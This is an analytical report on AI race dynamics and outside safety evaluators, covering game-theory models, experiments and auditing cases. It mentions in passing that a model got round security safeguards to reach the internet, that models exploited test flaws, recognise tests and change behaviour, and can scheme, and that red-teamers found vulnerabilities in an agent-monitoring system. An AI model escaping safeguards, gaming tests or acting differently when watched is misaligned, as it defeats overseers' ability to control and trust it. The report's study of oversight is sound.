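A developer might invite an evaluator mainly to look responsible. Suppose that customers and officials trust any developer that hosts an evaluator, whether or not the developer tests thoroughly, and that this trust adds 1 to each payoff in the running example. The payoffs for testing rise from 6 to 7 and from 1 to 2, and those for cutting rise from 8 to 9 and from 3 to 4. Cutting is still better by 2, and both developers now earn more than before when neither tests thoroughly.

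Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, criticizes Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic, and that the company can withdraw whatever authority it grants. To Gyges, presenting the arrangement as a real check therefore looks like an attempt to avoid oversight. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, similarly argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's rules make captured evaluations look independent.

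OpenAI's recent conduct gives the critics some support. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to the company, citing a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the outside investigation into the Hugging Face break-in and supplied data on only one week of it. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors and presented them as meeting its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that Altman's September promise of employee-like access had gone further. The Accord let OpenAI claim to have kept its word while falling short of that promise.

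Evaluators reply in part that they have never claimed as much authority as others give them. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR denied having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude and described its early work on them as informal pilots. It did not want people to think it was providing meaningful oversight, and said its main goal was to develop methods that any evaluator, including a government, could use. METR has also disclosed its staff's social ties to AI companies in its own reports, where Gyges found them. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out Apollo's policies on the same problem.

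Evaluators' published findings do more than their disclaimers to keep their work from being treated as an endorsement. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. A company that only wanted a flattering endorsement would have gained little from this. But the report only informs people who see it, and someone who hears only that OpenAI works with METR may still give the company credit for whatever METR would have criticised.

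### When alarming results raise the prize

Evaluators might also speed up the race by advertising how powerful the latest models are. The policy writer Anton Leicht made this argument in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, soon after OpenAI released o1 in 2024. Leicht considers evaluation essential to good AI policy but thinks it rewards the wrong findings. News that a model *can* scheme against its users gets about the same headline whether it does so in 1 percent of trials or 50 percent. The developer may welcome such news because the ability to scheme also makes the model sound capable, which could attract buyers.

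METR's best-known work is a chart of how long people take to do the software tasks that AI models complete half the time. It shows how much attention a capability result can get. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) judged that no other data on AI progress had captured the public's attention in the same way. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the chart for relying on contrived tasks and a small, biased sample of people, and argues that the chart convinced even experts because it made a popular story look rigorous.

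In Gan's model, a more valuable prize leads to a faster race. Racing developers would spend about 8 percent of their computing power on capability research if the prize made up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, and 95 percent if it made up three-quarters. An evaluator that persuaded companies or their investors that the prize was larger could therefore do harm. But a result that persuaded them of greater danger would give them reason to slow down, and many alarming findings suggest both a larger prize and greater danger. The fame of METR's chart doesn't show which effect was stronger, or whether the chart changed any developer's plans.

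METR has also published less exciting results, including a study that found software developers worked more slowly when they used AI. METR (2025) explained that it writes its own short summaries of such findings because people who know less about the research would otherwise write them, perhaps with less care. METR (2026) also warned against reading too much into the trend on its chart. The tasks behind the trend are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last for months require people to work together.

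Leicht's other worry is that policymakers will get used to ignoring evaluations. When a company releases a model despite an alarming result and nothing terrible happens, the next warning is easier to dismiss. Leicht thinks evaluators should publicly call for the company to stop if a result shows a serious present danger. If it shows only where the technology is heading, they should make that clear and avoid raising alarm too early.

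Leicht's remedy is for evaluators, or some neutral body, to attach a recommendation to each evaluation, ranging from "don't release this at all" to release without limits. People could then check afterwards whether anyone had raised a false alarm. A recommendation would also make it harder for a company to take credit for an evaluation while ignoring its findings. But evaluators would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is partly a political question. Leicht had warned that political opponents would exploit evaluators' links to safety campaigners, and Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some had already been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work.

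### Claims too vague to check

Most plans for evaluation assume that developers make claims which an outsider can confirm or refute. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, doubts that this holds for the risk of people losing control of AI. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught their models only to do well on those tests. If AI starts to improve itself rapidly, a risk assessment could also be out of date within months.

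According to Cotra, companies' statements about this danger are too vague to verify or disprove cleanly, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. An auditor who confirmed such statements would therefore confirm little. In the NPR report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) likewise described widespread questions about the state of the science.

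Cotra concludes that outside investigators should first produce more evidence. They would propose explanations for a model's behaviour, find ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Anthropic, with a somewhat different emphasis, gives evaluators information it considers too sensitive to publish, and they share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

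Publishing the evidence would help competitors learn from one another. Cotra thinks they do this mainly through public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. Publication would also let outside scientists, who gain much less from rapid progress than company employees do, help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators themselves, so a company would benefit less from choosing a friendly one. Cotra acknowledges that trade secrets and limited staff make full openness impossible. METR's own report on the Hugging Face break-in described its methods but left out the prompts and code.

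Cotra's objection applies more to claims like "We are unlikely to lose control of this model," which are very hard to check, than to claims like "We ran the agreed tests on the version we released." The second kind is much easier to check because an evaluator can inspect the records and repeat some of the tests. The running example depends on this second kind, since each developer needs to know only whether its rival tested as thoroughly as it promised. Evaluators could therefore put developers on an equal footing before anyone knows how to prove a model safe. But the developers might then all pay for the same uninformative tests.

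Written arguments about risk can also become specific enough to criticise. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk from automated AI research was acceptable, and expected the company to revise the public version to reflect changes METR had already assessed. It has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report. These reviews can expose a gap in the reasoning, but they don't provide the scientific knowledge needed to fill it.

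Checking a developer's speed may be easier than checking its claims about safety. An evaluator with access to a company's data centres could measure how much computing power goes into capability research without having to determine whether the resulting models are safe. A company could still progress faster on the same computing power by finding better methods, so a limit on computing power would need regular revision. But if sceptics are right that the reward for speed drives the race, evaluators could start by verifying a limit on speed, provided governments or developers agree to set one.

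## How strong is the pressure to cut testing short?

Supporters of all four positions assume that competition pushes developers to test less than they otherwise would, but they disagree about how strongly. If the pressure is mild, a credible report that a rival has tested may be enough to keep a developer testing. If the prize for finishing first outweighs everything else, as in Gan's model, evaluators can do little without a change in the rules. The evidence comes from mathematical models, experiments with small stakes, and a few public episodes at AI companies.

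### When developers cut corners and all lose by it

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built the race model that they later used to study punishments and promises. In the model, an unsafe developer moves *s* times as fast as a safe one but has a probability *r* of losing its winnings in a disaster. Two developers of the same kind finish together and split the prize.

Suppose the prize is so large that the cost of precautions and the revenue earned along the way hardly matter. The model averages payoffs over the rounds played, so finishing sooner also raises a developer's payoff. One developer's payoffs are as follows, on a scale where two safe developers get 50 each.

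| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 100*s*(1 − *r*) | 50*s*(1 − *r*) |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if 50 is more than 50*s*(1 − *r*), which means that

*r* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Whether developers actually become safe is a separate matter. They copy whoever is doing better, and the behaviour that tends to take over is the one that earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. Against that mix, a safe developer averages 25 and an unsafe one averages 75*s*(1 − *r*). Safety therefore spreads only if

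*r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

Between these two values of *r*, developers cut corners even though they would all gain from safety. If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, this range runs from 0.33 to 0.78, as in the model of promises. Han and colleagues consider forced safety over-regulation below this range and unnecessary above it.

Both games from the running example occur inside this zone. If *r* is 0.6, two safe developers get 50 each, two unsafe ones get 30 each, and a lone unsafe developer gets 60 while its rival gets nothing, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If *r* is 0.7, a lone unsafe developer gets only 45, so a developer does better by being safe if its rival is safe, and the game is a stag hunt. But a lone safe developer still gets nothing, so each developer has to be at least 82 percent sure that its rival will be safe before safety is the better choice. The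 game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at *r* = 1 − 1/(2*s*), which is 0.67 here. Between 0.67 and 0.78, an evaluator's assurance that the rival is safe could be enough to make developers choose safety. In the larger part of the zone, from 0.33 to 0.67, someone would have to change the payoffs.

| Speed of unsafe developers (*s*) | Zone begins | Prisoner's dilemma becomes stag hunt | Zone ends |
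|---|---|---|---|
| 1.125 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The first row would fit a developer that could release an AI model every 16 weeks but would need 18 with thorough testing. Even this small delay creates a wide zone, because in this model of the race the developer that finishes first takes the whole prize, even if it leads by only a day. Askell and colleagues doubted that being first is worth so much in AI. If the runner-up kept part of the market, developers would gain less by cutting corners.

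The lower boundary also reflects only the developers' interests. If each disaster harmed the public as much as it harmed the developer, then with *s* at 1.5, unsafe development would be better overall only if *r* were below one-sixth instead of one-third. Some of what counts as over-regulation in the model would therefore be worthwhile.

The pressure to cut testing short also depends on the length of the race. If the final prize is so distant that developers care mainly about revenue in each round, a developer can do well by starting safely and then copying its rival. With the model's standard costs and no chance that outsiders catch an unsafe developer, this strategy prevails once *r* exceeds 0.25, even though developers as a group would earn more from unsafe development until *r* reached 0.5. A belief that powerful AI will arrive within a few years therefore adds to the pressure.

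### What more rivals do

In the same model, adding developers widens the zone. With five developers and *s* at 1.5, the zone runs from 0.33 to 0.94. Having more developers makes it more likely that at least one is unsafe and wins.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, they shift some of those resources from safety to speed. Gan finds that more developers usually speed up research as well, though they may not under another assumption about the contest.

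When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that succeeds. An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI brings the winner 100 if all goes well, but has a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100, including those that dropped out. The expected value is then 40 − 60 = −20 for the winner and −60 for every other firm. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, each would rather do it first.

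Dziuda gives this explanation in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. It could account for why executives warn of disaster while investing billions. It also implies that companies have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a common rule would free each of them from having to keep up.

A single careful firm can do more good in this newer model than in the prisoner's dilemma. If one firm credibly commits to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, the others slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In the prisoner's dilemma of the running example, A's best choice is the same whatever B does. In the newer model, speed comes in degrees, and a firm presumably needs less of it to keep up with a slower rival. But the others must believe the commitment, and a company's own announcement may not be enough to convince them.

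Limiting resources does not always help. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of a catastrophe once AGI arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical level. When there are few firms, extra resources may let each do more safety work as well as more capability work.

### People and language models in a simulated race

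People may not behave as these models assume. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them, and asked each to run a company in a technology race. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

In every round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. Safe play moved a player forward 1 step, and unsafe play 1.5. Each player earned 1 if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and neither player knew when it would end. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100, and players who tied shared it.

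A winner who had always been unsafe then had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the group. A winner who had been unsafe half the time faced half that risk. Under these rules, players who never change their choice would earn the following average payoffs.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Lone unsafe player | Lone safe player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
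| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10 percent, unsafe play is always better for the individual and slightly better for the pair. The 60 and 90 percent groups faced a stag hunt, at least if players stick to one choice, because a player who is certain that the rival will play safe does best by playing safe too. Yet people often chose unsafe development in all three groups, and about as often at 60 percent as at 90 percent.

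Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that people who liked gambling would be less careful. The data supported neither prediction. When they looked for other patterns, the clearest was that people responded to what their rivals did. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, but the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

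If companies behaved the same way, proof that a rival was testing could reduce the pressure to cut testing short, as in a stag hunt. But Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they caution that the patterns don't show cause and effect. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition.

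In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game. They compared 60 records of play from each model with those of 340 people from the earlier experiment.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
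| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

A high rate of unsafe play doesn't always indicate recklessness. Claude Opus 5 played unsafely almost every time at the lowest risk level, where mutual unsafe play has a slightly higher payoff, and almost never at the highest. Most models also varied their play much less than people did. Nearly all of GPT-5-nano's games followed a few cautious patterns, whereas people played in every style that Pham and colleagues identified.

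The instructions given to models could affect their choices more than the game itself. Pham and colleagues gave some models a description of the executive they were playing, on a six-step scale from cautious to risk-loving. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among human players, taste for risk, measured before the game, was almost unrelated to their choices.

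It is also unclear whether the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. In another check, swapping the code letters for safe and unsafe changed how it played.

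In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of rivals, as might be expected from the theory, but the payoffs and instructions also changed with group size. These results are more informative about how to test language models than about how company executives behave. They could become more relevant if companies let AI agents decide when a product is ready.

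### Reports of shorter tests

Evidence from the companies themselves is more direct but less complete. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time and resources it spent on safety testing. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. They said that staff and outside testers had recently had only days to evaluate new models, and that some had less than a week for o3, a reasoning model OpenAI was about to release. Testers had six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the tests.

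OpenAI answered that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Both accounts could be true. Software can run thousands of standard questions in the time a person needs for a few, so a shorter test is not necessarily weaker. Automation helps less with dangers nobody has thought to write a question about, which may be the kind that took GPT-4's testers two months to find. METR also wrote that it had examined o3 before its release in a relatively short time.

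Several companies released models in the spring and summer of 2025 without the usual safety documentation. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a short report on it about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a separate safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its safety documentation in August.

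A company with a missing report may have tested its model fully but be late writing up the results because its staff have moved on to the next model. Until the report appears, though, customers and rivals can't tell whether the company tested, and in a stag hunt that uncertainty alone can make a developer cut its own testing short.

### Companies that slowed down

Two of the leading developers each slowed down alone in 2026, so the pressure is not overwhelming. OpenAI paused in the summer after the Hugging Face break-in. In September it also held back the training of its most powerful models, after one of them got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (第一财经, 2026), a Chinese business news report, says that OpenAI also suspended evaluations of those models and described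 a real competitive disadvantage.

Anthropic's leaders called for a slower pace in September too, and the company later postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. The same Chinese report adds that Anthropic would wait longer if it had not met its safety standards by then, was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety-related projects, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Lotz reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to help improve later ones.

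These delays are large compared with the gaps between companies. Amodei describes American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). A developer with a three-month lead would lose half of it by waiting six weeks.

However, OpenAI gave up time on its most advanced model but kept nearly all its computing power in use. 凤凰网's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, gives the company's figures for a week in August when it restricted work on models of Astra's class. Those models' share of its graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI, fell by 59.2 percent. Other models received 17.2 percent more, which made up for about 85 percent of the reduction. If these two groups account for all the chips in question, total use fell by only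 about 2 percent.

OpenAI slowed down both times after discovering a serious failure, which would have raised its estimate of the danger. In the race model, a high enough *r* makes precautions worthwhile even for a selfish developer. Anthropic reported no incident of its own behind its delay, so its decision is stronger evidence that a company can resist the pressure. But in September Amodei had urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. Anthropic was also then widely seen as the leader, and a leader can delay somewhat without losing first place.

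Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, and claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Amodei also admits that the company's strategy involves a conflict, because a leading company has the most influence over its rivals' safety practices, but staying in the lead makes the whole field move faster.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. The endorsements required little of them. OpenAI and Anthropic did give something up through their delays, but those delays concerned training and security, so they don't show that either company tested its finished models for longer.

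### A race in which quality can be measured

Structural biology offers better measurements. Researchers in the field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive records when a team collected its data, when it deposited the finished structure, and objective measures of quality, such as how fine the detail is and how well the structure fits the data.

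The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these records in *Race to the Bottom* (2025). They estimated each structure's likely importance from what scientists already knew about the protein. Structures that looked more important attracted more competing teams, who finished them faster and did lower-quality work.

A comparison by Hill and Stein is strong evidence that racing itself lowered the quality of work on promising proteins. They looked at structural genomics groups, large publicly supported projects whose scientists had less to gain from publishing first. Among these scientists, the link between a protein's promise and hurried, poorer work was much weaker. If the main cause were that important proteins are harder to work on, the link should have been about as strong for them as for other scientists.

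In a separate study, *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein found that a team beaten to publication received about 20 percent fewer citations than the winner. That modest difference was apparently enough to make scientists in these races hurry. Racing lowered quality even though the quality measures were public and other scientists could see which structures were poor. This counts against the hope that making quality visible is always enough to protect it.

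A mistake can do more harm to an AI developer than to a structural biology team. Another team can improve an imprecise protein structure later, and an error seldom ruins the team that made it. An AI developer that releases a dangerous model may face lawsuits, lost customers or worse, so it has more reason to be careful. But it also has far more to gain from being first. Hill and Stein's results make it more likely that racing reduces testing in AI, but because of these differences we can't tell from them by how much.

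### What nobody has measured

No public record shows how long each AI developer tests each model. The reports released with new models usually list the tests and their results, but they rarely include when testing started, how many people worked on it or how much computing power it used. The *Financial Times* figures come from a few people's recollections of one company, and no similar account covers its main rivals over the same years.

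Even a complete list of testing dates could mislead, because a shorter test can involve more labour. Forty people testing for 10 days do 400 person-days of work, while five people testing for 60 days do 300. Automated tests complicate the comparison further. A useful record would also show whether the company tested the version it later released, and how many serious problems testers were still finding when they stopped. If they were still finding new ones every day, the company probably stopped too soon.

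Measuring the effect of competition is harder still, because nobody can observe how much a developer would have tested without rivals. Hill and Stein compared scientists who cared a lot about being first with others who cared less, but AI has no obvious equivalent of the second group. Researchers could instead check whether a developer shortens its tests when a competitor announces a rival model, or compare models that face close competition with specialised ones that don't. Both approaches would need internal dates that companies rarely publish.

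The two quantities in the race model are just as uncertain. The several weeks that OpenAI lost on Astra give a rough idea of how much caution slows a developer, but that figure includes security work and comes from an unusual episode. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much skipping particular tests raises the risk of disaster. Without both numbers, we can't tell whether today's developers are in the zone where all would gain from a rule or, if they are, whether they are in the part of it where assurance about rivals would be enough.

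## Can outside evaluators detect cut corners and stay honest?

An evaluator helps only if it notices that a developer has cut testing short and is willing to report it. This is true whether developers need a penalty or only reassurance about their rivals. An evaluator may lack the skill, access or time to notice. It may also keep quiet because the developer pays its fees, or because its staff hope to work for the developer one day.

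### How good an evaluator has to be

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds private evaluators to the race model in which unsafe developers move faster but may lose everything in a disaster. Every developer must work with an evaluator, and the detection rate is the probability that the evaluator catches an unsafe developer. The evaluator or the government then slows or stops any developer that is caught. A revised version appeared in a physics journal (Bova, 2024).

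Suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and have a 50% risk of disaster. Apart from the lost time, precautions take almost no resources. The evaluator detects unsafe developers at rate *q* and stops any it detects. One developer's payoffs are as follows, on the earlier scale where two safe developers get 50 each.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 50 | 100*q* |
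| Developer is unsafe | 75(1 − *q*) | 37.5(1 − *q*²) |

A safe developer can beat an unsafe rival only if the evaluator catches the rival. If only one developer is unsafe and the evaluator misses it, that developer gets 100 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 75. If both are unsafe, one of them can still win unless the evaluator catches both, which happens with probability *q*².

The payoff table in both versions of the paper omits the factor of 1.5 from the lower-left cell. The factor belongs there because Bova and colleagues, like Han and colleagues, average payoffs over the length of the race.

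| Detection rate | Both safe | Lone safe developer | Lone unsafe developer | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 75 | 37.5 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 20 | 60 | 36 |
| 1/3 | 50 | 33.3 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 60 | 30 | 24 |

Whatever its rival does, a developer does better by being safe if the evaluator catches more than one-third of unsafe developers, and by being unsafe if it catches fewer. An evaluator can therefore miss almost two-thirds of unsafe developers and still remove the incentive to cut corners.

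The evaluator has to catch a larger share of unsafe developers if the danger is smaller or the punishment milder. At a disaster risk of 0.4, it has to catch about 44 percent for safety to be the better choice against any rival. If the risk is 0.5 but the evaluator only slows an unsafe developer to half the speed of a safe one, it has to catch 60 percent. Bova and colleagues use this milder punishment in their main simulations because governments have rarely managed to shut a powerful company out of its market.

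Nobody has measured the detection rate of an AI evaluator, but a rate of one-third may be achievable for some kinds of cheating. Suppose a developer claims to have run 100 tests but skipped five. An evaluator that picks eight tests at random and asks for the records has a 35 percent chance of picking at least one skipped test. If the developer skipped only one, the evaluator would have to check 34 tests to have a one-third chance of finding it. These figures assume that the developer can't influence which tests the evaluator picks and can't forge the records.

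A developer can also run every test on the list but run some badly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that a model's score depends heavily on the tools and computing power available to it. In hacking tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a tenfold increase in the amount of text a model could process improved its performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the highest limit tested. A developer that set a low limit could truthfully report having run the test while missing much of what its model could do. To catch this, an evaluator has to examine how the developer ran the test or repeat it with more resources.

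Evaluators can misjudge a model in either direction. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the tests. Models can also recognise a test and change their behaviour, which lowers the detection rate.

### Paying for catches or paying for vigilance

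Diligent evaluation costs more than careless evaluation. In the main version of the model, a diligent evaluator loses 1 for each developer it examines, while a careless one breaks even and never catches a developer cutting corners. Developers can tell which kind of evaluator they have, and some take precautions only if it is diligent. The government can't tell the two kinds apart, so it has to design a payment that makes diligence worthwhile.

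Suppose the government offers 1.2 per developer, and developers are safe only when the evaluator is diligent.

| When the government pays | Diligent evaluator's profit | Careless evaluator's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Only if the evaluator catches an unsafe developer | −1 | 0 |
| Always, unless the evaluator misses an unsafe developer | 0.2 | 0 |

Evaluators who are paid only for catching developers who cut corners lose money by being diligent, because the developers they examine behave well and there is nobody to catch. The evaluators then become careless, and developers go back to cutting corners. A larger bounty wouldn't help, since diligent evaluators would still have nothing to collect it for.

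The last rule, which Bova and colleagues call a "vigilant incentive", pays evaluators for deterring unsafe behaviour. A diligent evaluator keeps its payment because the developers it examines are safe, while a careless one loses it because developers take advantage by behaving unsafely and it fails to catch them. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of diligence, which is 1 in this example.

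In their simulations, this rule made diligent evaluators common where they were most needed, but some evaluators remained careless. If developers are habitually safe no matter who examines them, careless evaluators have no cut corners to miss, so they keep their payment just as diligent ones do. Evaluators then become complacent, and developers can cut corners again.

The rule could also deter evaluators from entering the market, since missing one violation might ruin their business. Paying evaluators for catching violations, on the other hand, tempts them to exaggerate what they find. Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system could create the same temptation if it gave the best ratings to evaluators that reported the most violations.

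An evaluator can be denied payment for missing a violation only if somebody else discovers the violation. Bova and colleagues expect governments to discover missed violations by monitoring AI incidents. But a serious accident reveals an evaluator's carelessness only after the harm is done, and an untested product may cause no accident for years. A second evaluator could discover the problem sooner by repeating a random sample of the first evaluator's work.

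### When the developer chooses and pays the evaluator

Evaluators usually get their work, and often their fees, from the companies they examine. Bova and colleagues expect AI developers to pay more to evaluators they think will judge them favourably. An evaluator can benefit from this without lying by choosing to reveal very little.

In a 1999 model by the economist Alessandro Lizzeri, sellers know the quality of their products and buyers don't. A single certifier sets a fee and decides how much to disclose about the products. Lizzeri found that the certifier may earn the most by disclosing almost nothing.

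The three products from the lemons example, worth 90, 60 and 30 to informed buyers, show why. Buyers assume that a product without a certificate is the worst one and offer 30 for it. If the certificate states a product's exact value, the certifier can earn at most 60, by charging 30 each to the developers of the two better products. If it instead gives the same certificate to everyone who pays, buyers offer 60, the average value, for any certified product. All three developers are then willing to pay 30 for a certificate, because it raises the offer they get from 30 to 60, and the certifier earns 90.

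The certifier could earn the same 90 by refusing the worst product and charging the other two developers 45 each. But the thorough developer needs the certifier to distinguish thorough testing from partial testing, and the certifier gains nothing by doing so.

Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead them to disclose everything, because sellers of good products prefer a certifier that reveals more. This works if sellers have to convince sceptical buyers, but it may not if they only need a pass that the government will accept. A 2013 study by Victor Bennett and colleagues looked at 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where private garages do the testing. Garages that faced more competition were more lenient, presumably because drivers take their cars where they expect them to pass.

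An AI developer that wants to win over a cautious bank has reason to choose a strict evaluator. But if developers had to pass an evaluation and could choose among licensed private evaluators, as some American proposals might allow, they would have the same reason as drivers to choose a lenient one. The government would then have to check the evaluators' work closely.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

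The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court order had required factories there with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to randomly assign 473 factories to either the existing system or a new one.

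The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements, a procedure called a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Engineers also took measurements at factories in the existing system and found that 59 percent exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. Auditors had reported that only 7 percent did. Many of the false reports put emissions just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory's emissions met a limit.

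Auditors in the existing system reported only about 12 percent of the factories that broke the particle limit, even if every violation they reported was real. That is far below the one-third needed in the race example. If false reports about particles also fell by 80 percent, the new system would have raised the share reported to about 82 percent.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully at the factories in the new system, so they evidently knew how to measure pollution and were choosing not to report it truthfully under the old one.

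Factories in the new system also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical variation among factories. The heaviest polluters made most of the reduction. These factories had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced several changes together, so the main results don't show how well random assignment would have worked without back-checks. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. An engineer can return to a chimney with a standard instrument and compare the new reading with the auditor's. Back-checks in AI would work best for questions with similarly clear answers, such as whether a developer ran an agreed test on the model it released.

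### When Boeing's employees certified its aircraft

Aircraft certification in the United States relies on people even closer to the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the model for Amodei's proposed gate, lets employees of some manufacturers do much of the certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees answered to managers who also had to deliver aircraft on time.

Boeing rushed to develop the 737 MAX after Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of the competing A320. New software on the MAX could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. Two MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

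A House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of this result but did not report it to the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of such employees who answered said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

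Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down the software. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about how the software worked.

Delegation has advantages, since a manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft better than most outsiders. Flying also became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on company employees. After the crashes, Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the people who act on its behalf and banned companies from interfering with their work.

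Gujarat's auditors came from outside the factories and Boeing's certifiers from inside the company, but both depended on the organisation they were checking. Likewise, moving an evaluator into an AI developer's offices can help it learn more without making it more independent, and an evaluator from a separate organisation may still have reasons to please the developer.

### Who pays and staffs AI evaluators

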